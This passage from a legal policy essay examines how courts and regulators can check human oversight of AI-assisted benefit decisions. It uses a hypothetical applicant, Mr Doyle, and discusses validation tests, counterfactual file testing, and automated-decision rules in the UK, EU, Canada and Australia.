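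A validation study tests the software instead of the officers. The department could ask experienced staff to mark every important fact about the four factors in 300 old files, then count how many appear in the summaries. It should report each factor separately, because a tool that includes 99% of the facts about savings but 75% of those about relatives may have a respectable average and still mislead officers about relatives in many cases. After *Bridges*, an authority that has no such information about its own tool is in a weak position, at least under the equality duty.

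*AI and Public Law*, a lecture that Sales (2025) gave to government lawyers, lists four things that courts should check the human decision-maker has considered: whether the system's inputs are relevant to the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, how important the factors outside the system are, and how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction. Sales takes the list from the legal scholar Marion Oswald. It suits a department choosing a tool, but it is too demanding for a caseworker who has 20 files to decide in a day and no means of measuring accuracy. The department would have to answer most of these questions once and tell its officers the results.

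Seeded errors and validation studies can change what a court should infer from Mr Doyle's file, even though they aren't direct evidence about his case. Suppose the summary omitted the night shifts, the officer's reasons don't mention them, and officers who notice such an omission mention the missing fact nine times in ten. The probability that this officer missed the shifts is about 87% if officers in that department notice 60% of omissions, and about 34% if they notice 95%. On the balance of probabilities, the officer's silence would therefore be enough to prove Mr Doyle's case at the 60% rate but not at the 95% rate.

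### Changing one fact in 200 files

A department can also test whether a factor affects the software's recommendations. Suppose it takes 200 past files, 120 of which the software recommended refusing. It changes only that factor in every file and runs the software again. Because the software can give different answers on the same file, the department also runs the unaltered files a second time.

| Change to each file | Refusals that became awards | Awards that became refusals |
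|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3 |
| The applicant needs twice as much help | 68 | 2 |
| The relative works four nights a week | 44 | 2 |
| Savings are £10,000 lower | 28 | 3 |
| The hospital warns that another fall could be fatal | 4 | 3 |

Need, relatives and savings clearly affect the recommendation. When the relative worked nights, 44 of the 120 refusals turned into awards, compared with three by chance. The hospital's warning changed seven recommendations in all, and running the program again changed six. The department has found no sign that the program responds to risk, although a test of this size could miss an effect of a few percentage points.

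Mr Doyle's lawyer cannot conclude from this that the department ignored a mandatory factor. The law requires an officer to consider the risk, but an officer may think hard about it in every case and still lawfully give it no weight, unless doing so is irrational. A factor given no weight never changes the result. The test also measures what the program does, but the duty belongs to the officer, who may read the hospital's warning and reject the program's recommendation. For the same reason, the 44 changed recommendations do not show that any officer thought about relatives.

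The result should still worry the department, because nobody there decided that risk should have no weight. In the Ealing case, the Court of Appeal let the Audit Commission adopt another body's weightings, reasoning that it must have known them. This department now knows that the program's recommendation takes no account of risk. It can correct the program, or tell officers about the omission and require them to weigh risk themselves. If it does neither, it will struggle to defend refusals that only repeat the recommendation. It would also have to explain how a warning of death could rationally make no difference in 200 cases.

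The department can bring the experiment closer to the legal question by counting how many summaries mention the hospital's warning, rather than how many recommendations change. If 190 do, nearly all the officers learn of the warning and can decide how much weight to give it. If only 70 do, officers who relied on the other 130 summaries would have decided without knowing about it.

The original version works better for forbidden factors, because the law prohibits them from influencing the decision. If changing only the applicant's religion altered 25 recommendations, when six would have changed by chance, the department could not defend the result by saying that its officers decide how much weight to give religion.

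European law may let an individual demand something similar for a single case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the credit company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh the competing interests.

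The ruling builds on the SCHUFA case, in which the court decided when a credit score counts as an automated decision. An explanation of this sort would help Mr Doyle if he learned from it that the program would have recommended an award with savings below £10,000. He could answer that he has only £3,000 left after paying for the roof. He still would not know whether the officer had looked at the builder's quote.

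### What current rules demand

Canada has one of the broadest rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer has the final say, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Before a department uses such a system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which determines what further requirements apply, and publish the results. It must update the assessment if the system's functions change, and must tell people about the automation before it decides their cases.

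This produces useful evidence about the system but little about any one decision. Even if a department assessed its summary tool perfectly before launch, the officer could still refuse Mr Doyle without opening his file.

In British data protection law, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Since February 2026, if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved, however much the software influenced the outcome.

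Mr Doyle has these rights if the officer handling his case only clicked "approve", but not if the officer was meaningfully involved. A department therefore has a reason to exaggerate its officer's role, and should have to prove any claim that the officer was meaningfully involved.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) comes closest of these rules to asking for evidence of deliberation. It says that the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, be trained to understand the system's limits, and consider the relevant data. The reviewer has to review every decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Organisations should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

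That guidance is a draft, and in November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their process need only include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if the official never takes it.

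Britain also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which central government departments publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. The standard is government policy, not statute. The Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that by 2025 the charity's own register listed 55 tools used in administrative decisions. Mr Doyle could learn from a published record that the summary tool exists and then ask for his summary, but the record would contain nothing about his claim.

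The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further on paper. It treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand the output, remain alert to automation bias and override the result. Public bodies that use them must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

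Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The rules for this group of systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the Act but depends on the same high-risk category, so it may be of little use before then. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people, so a department might argue that a tool that merely summarises files is exempt.

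Australia is still writing its rules. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) says that a system that makes the decision itself needs express authority in legislation. It also warns that Senate committees will ask whether the system might fetter a discretion. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026), from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the Privacy Act must list in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) notes that the regulator's guidance applies this duty even where a human reviews the output. That is wider than the British safeguards, but a privacy policy does not show how an officer treated Mr Doyle.

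In July 2026, the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a broader framework. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes some of the disputes behind it. Since November 2025, a compulsory tool has used data that human assessors enter to classify how much support older people receive, and the assessors could not override it. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. Evidence that the assessors had deliberated could not have supported those classifications, because the assessors had no power to act on their own conclusions.

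A 2026 bill on disability insurance goes further by allowing computers to make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that the bill's explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The majority in *Pintarich* held that a decision requires a mental process. A statute can remove that requirement, leaving no human deliberation to prove. Applicants would then depend entirely on tests of the software and on a proper appeal, yet Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review.

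In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a rival bill that would create a public register of systems and let humans override automated decisions. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill while it consults on its own framework.

### How far judicial review should change

None of these rules requires a department to show what its officer did with Mr Doyle's four factors, so that remains a question for judicial review. Lord Sales thinks judges already have some of the tools they need but should change how they gather evidence. In *AI and Public Law* he suggests that an authority should have to explain an automated system candidly before a claim begins. He also suggests that judges should be more willing to hear experts, perhaps with cross-examination, and to extend the three-month time limit where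 a system is opaque. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he would consider making the authority explain how the system works and what results it produces, since the authority holds that information.

These changes would help Mr Doyle more than a new legal test would. He cannot know that the summary contains an invented alarm until someone shows him the summary.

Sales is more cautious about statistics. He cites a 2021 case in which the UK Supreme Court said judges are poorly equipped to calculate whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. On that view, a department whose officers miss 40% of planted faults has not necessarily acted unlawfully. But a judge could still use the figure as evidence of what probably happened in an individual case, which is a much more familiar task.

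Sales is least persuasive when he suggests that courts should in principle be more willing to accept reasons given after an automated decision, because a system may be unable to generate them immediately. Current language models can, and the greater danger is that they can generate equally good reasons a year later, after somebody has sued. Sales does add that judges should look carefully at late reasons, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the result.

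The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) says that judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, and that public law developed to hold human officials accountable. The Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to examine which systems departments use and what legal barriers they face. It may then propose a general legal framework, separate rules for particular departments or only a guide to good practice. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) announced a similar review in April.

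Huq thinks existing law can deal with much of the problem, and relies on the *Tameside* case of 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, and the Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish them. He doubted that it could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether the council could manage without them, and the House of Lords held his order unlawful. Under *Tameside*, officials must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. Huq argues that where an authority relies heavily on an AI recommendation, that information includes whether the system is suitable and reliable.

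The difficulty is that courts require little inquiry. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whose textbook Huq discusses, questions whether that standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq replies that information about a system's reliability can become so central that no rational authority would proceed without it.

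Huq's answer works for a department that has never tested its tool. It is less convincing for one that ran a single small pilot and read the supplier's brochure. A judge might call that inquiry inadequate but not irrational. The police lost in *Bridges* because the equality duty is stricter, and Craig's position would bring ordinary benefit decisions closer to that standard. Neither approach would settle whether the officer read the daughter's letter, since both concern what the authority knew about its software.

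Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, fears that human oversight will become a formality. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies, concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and argued that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty tools. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool is appropriate and that evidence supports its proposed form of oversight. Testing whether officers catch seeded errors would supply such evidence, whereas collecting a signature on every file would not. His view also explains why more paperwork could backfire. If a department required a note on all four factors in every case, officers would soon ask the model to write the notes.

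Other scholars worry more about the harm slow decisions do. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that critics should compare software with actual human officials, who are also inconsistent, biased and hard to understand. An applicant who waits eight months for a carefully documented award has gone eight months without care. Sales quotes a minister as saying that a typical housing development application involves 4,000 pages and can take 18 months. An officer reading at the pace the judge in *Chetcuti* timed for himself would need about 29 hours to read one.

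The time officers spend on record-keeping depends on which records the law requires. At the rate in the Home Office's pilot, summaries would save roughly 3,800 hours over 10,000 cases. Spending six minutes writing notes on every case would use 1,000 of those hours. If officers wrote notes only where the applicant's evidence contradicted the recommendation, and that happened in 4,000 cases, the notes would take 400 hours. Storing the summaries and logging which pages officers open would take almost none of their time.
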